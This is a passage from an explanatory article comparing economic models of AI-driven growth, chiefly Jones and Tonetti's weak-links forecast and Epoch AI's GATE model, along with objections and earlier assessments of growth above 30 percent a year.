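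Part of the slow acceleration does not come from AI. To match the data, Z must shrink by 0.6 percent a year at the start of the simulation. This unexplained drag might reflect misallocated resources, and Jones and Tonetti assume that it slowly fades to zero. If it vanished and nothing else changed, growth per person would rise by 0.6 points, which is more than the increase from 2.0 to 2.5 percent by 2075. The drag may fade too slowly to account for all of that increase, but a forecast of "continuing historical patterns" that kept the drag would have shown even less acceleration.

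### How GATE links computing to output

*GATE* is an integrated assessment model, the kind climate economists use to represent the economy and the atmosphere together. It has three linked parts.

In the first part, the economy spends on chips, chip factories and data centres, and on research that improves hardware and software. This spending determines the stock of "effective compute", which is raw calculations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Frictions slow the build-up, and energy supply and the heat from computation can limit it.

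The second part turns computing power into automation in two ways. Training larger AI systems widens the range of tasks they can do, and running more copies adds "digital workers" to the tasks already in that range. The economy must divide its computing power between these two uses. Epoch AI considers two extreme assumptions about people who lose their tasks. Either they move smoothly to the remaining tasks, or they leave the workforce for good.

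In the third part, digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output. The user can add a fixed factor such as land. An imaginary planner decides how much of the output goes back into computing, aiming to maximise the value of present and future consumption. Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid guessing how competition between AI companies will develop.

A simplified example, not one of Epoch AI's settings, shows why automation can be so much faster in *GATE*. Suppose the training compute that tasks require is spread evenly over eight factors of ten. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, machines become able to do another eighth of all tasks every year and can do them all in eight years. If it grows threefold, this takes about 17 years. At Jones and Tonetti's historical rate, machines would take over only 13 percent of the remaining tasks in eight years. Automation can be faster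 in *GATE* because the economy can speed it up by spending more on computers, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model machines improve with the general stock of ideas, and research gets a constant share of output whatever the prospects.

Epoch AI provides an interactive version of GATE that lets users change the complementarity between AI and human work, the returns to research, the frictions in building capital, the limits of hardware efficiency and the computing power that full automation requires. The growth rates therefore depend on these settings, and a run with a low σ and large training requirements will be much closer to the slow forecast than a run with a high σ and small training requirements.

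The omissions in *GATE* push its results in different directions. It leaves out the availability and quality of data, which makes AI progress look too easy if data is the bottleneck, and it reduces all algorithmic progress to a single number. It also leaves out productivity growth outside AI, which makes growth look too low. Its list of tasks is fixed, so no new jobs appear, and the list doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive work. Demand is simplified too. For example, people don't choose between work and leisure or spend differently as they get richer.

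### Where the difference comes from

σ is the assumption that changes the answer most while people still do some of the work, as the table on free tasks shows. Jones and Tonetti fix it at 0.3, well below one. *GATE* also has bottlenecks, but the user decides how tight they are.

The speed of automation, including the automation of physical work, determines when machines can do every task. In a model that ranks all tasks on a single scale of computing power, plumbing is automated once computers are large enough. But a robot also needs a body, and the scale leaves out the time it takes to design, build and distribute millions of robots. Jones and Tonetti's data include farms and car factories, so their automation rate reflects how slowly physical equipment has spread in the past. That rate is a better guide to robots than to software, where the automation rate in their own ratings has risen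 substantially.

Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that the economy always invests 20 percent of output, with no adjustment costs. For capital to grow by 30 percent a year with 5 percent depreciation, output would have to reach 1.75 times the capital stock, compared with 0.4 times today. If the economy invested half of its output, the ratio would need to be only 0.7. In *GATE*, by contrast, the planner can raise the share of output invested when AI makes it worthwhile, but investing faster incurs higher adjustment costs.

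Installing capital quickly can be expensive. In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, output is half the capital stock, people invest 56 percent of output, and capital grows by 18 percent a year. With an adjustment cost, installing new capital equal to a fraction i of the stock within a year might cost i + 2i² instead of i. The same investment, which equals 28 percent of the capital stock, would then add only 20 percent to the stock, since 0.2 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.28. After depreciation of 10 percent, capital would grow by 10 percent a year instead of 18. Adding construction time would slow growth further but leave it far above anything in the slow forecast.

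The planner also knows the future. Companies that doubted AI would ever do most jobs would invest less in it, so Epoch AI added an option in which investors are uncertain and revise their beliefs as results arrive. In another option, investors ignore the benefits of their research to others. Both options should slow investment and automation compared with the basic version.

### Objections to the slow forecast

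Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, called the January draft a reasonable way to measure past automation, but one unlikely to make AI optimists change their forecasts. He proposed several changes to the model:

- Research improves all machines at once according to a fixed pattern. Companies would have strong reasons to aim it at the bottleneck tasks, where the gains are largest.
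- There is only one stock of ideas, so better AI cannot speed up AI research in particular.
- The returns to research come from decades in which people did the research. AI might make earlier discoveries easier to find and combine.
- Digital workers could be a separate input that grows through its own investment.
- Machines might help people within a bottleneck task instead of either replacing them or leaving them alone.

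The first two seem the most damaging. Separate stocks of ideas that speed one another up produce the rapid singularity in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues. Coey's digital workers change less than they appear to, because a machine that does a worker's job already counts as capital. They would, however, change the pattern of improvement, since one system would become good at many tasks at once.

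The March draft, which appeared 18 days after Coey's post, contains the computer-industry case, which the January summary of results does not mention. That case addresses the complaint that the model only extrapolates the past. The model still has no research directed at the bottlenecks and only one stock of ideas. Coey concedes that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak this summer, reports in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that the version of the paper behind the talk sets σ at 0.2 and the automation rate at about 2 percent. By the shortcut above, that would put the loop exactly at the threshold. The blogger disagrees with Jones about robots and thinks σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. The blogger expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030 and the economy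 to grow by at least 30 percent a year by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's fastest case.

The forecast for robots has little evidence behind it. It extrapolates from AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks to physical tasks, and from demonstrations by dexterous research robots to ordinary workplaces. The claim about σ also needs qualifying, because Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the limits after 2030, and if energy is a poor substitute for other inputs, a low elasticity would hold back a fully automated economy too. But the blogger is right that the historical data would show almost no effect of general-purpose AI, since the series end between 2017 and 2023.

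Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will raise growth, but he expects the large gains to wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He and Tonetti think people will keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. In his slides, he compares the wait to that for self-driving cars, which still had far to go twenty years after they proved themselves in a 2005 competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency. The comparison fits tasks in which a rare mistake can kill somebody better than it fits tasks like bookkeeping.

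### Earlier assessments of growth above 30 percent

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, shaped much of the current debate. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year and asked whether it could happen by 2100. Davidson argued that AI workers could restore the historical loop between population and ideas, because a richer economy can build more AI workers. He concluded that explosive growth this century was plausible but far from certain. His report drew on growth theory and long-run history, and did not model year by year how computing power becomes automation.

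In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to the same 30 percent figure. They judged most of them unlikely to be decisive, including the land and energy objection discussed earlier. They were less confident about four questions: how strictly governments will regulate AI, whether physical production will run into bottlenecks, how valuable abilities beyond the human range are, and how fast automation can proceed. They therefore thought explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but did not think anyone could be highly confident of it.

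Jones and Tonetti's work bears mainly on the second and last of those questions, and it supports more caution about timing than the review did. In the fast case, growth passes 30 percent a year only around 2050, three decades after machines everywhere begin to improve like computers. Their model does not include regulation. *GATE* users can only approximate it, for instance by making capital slower to install or raising the computing power that full automation requires.
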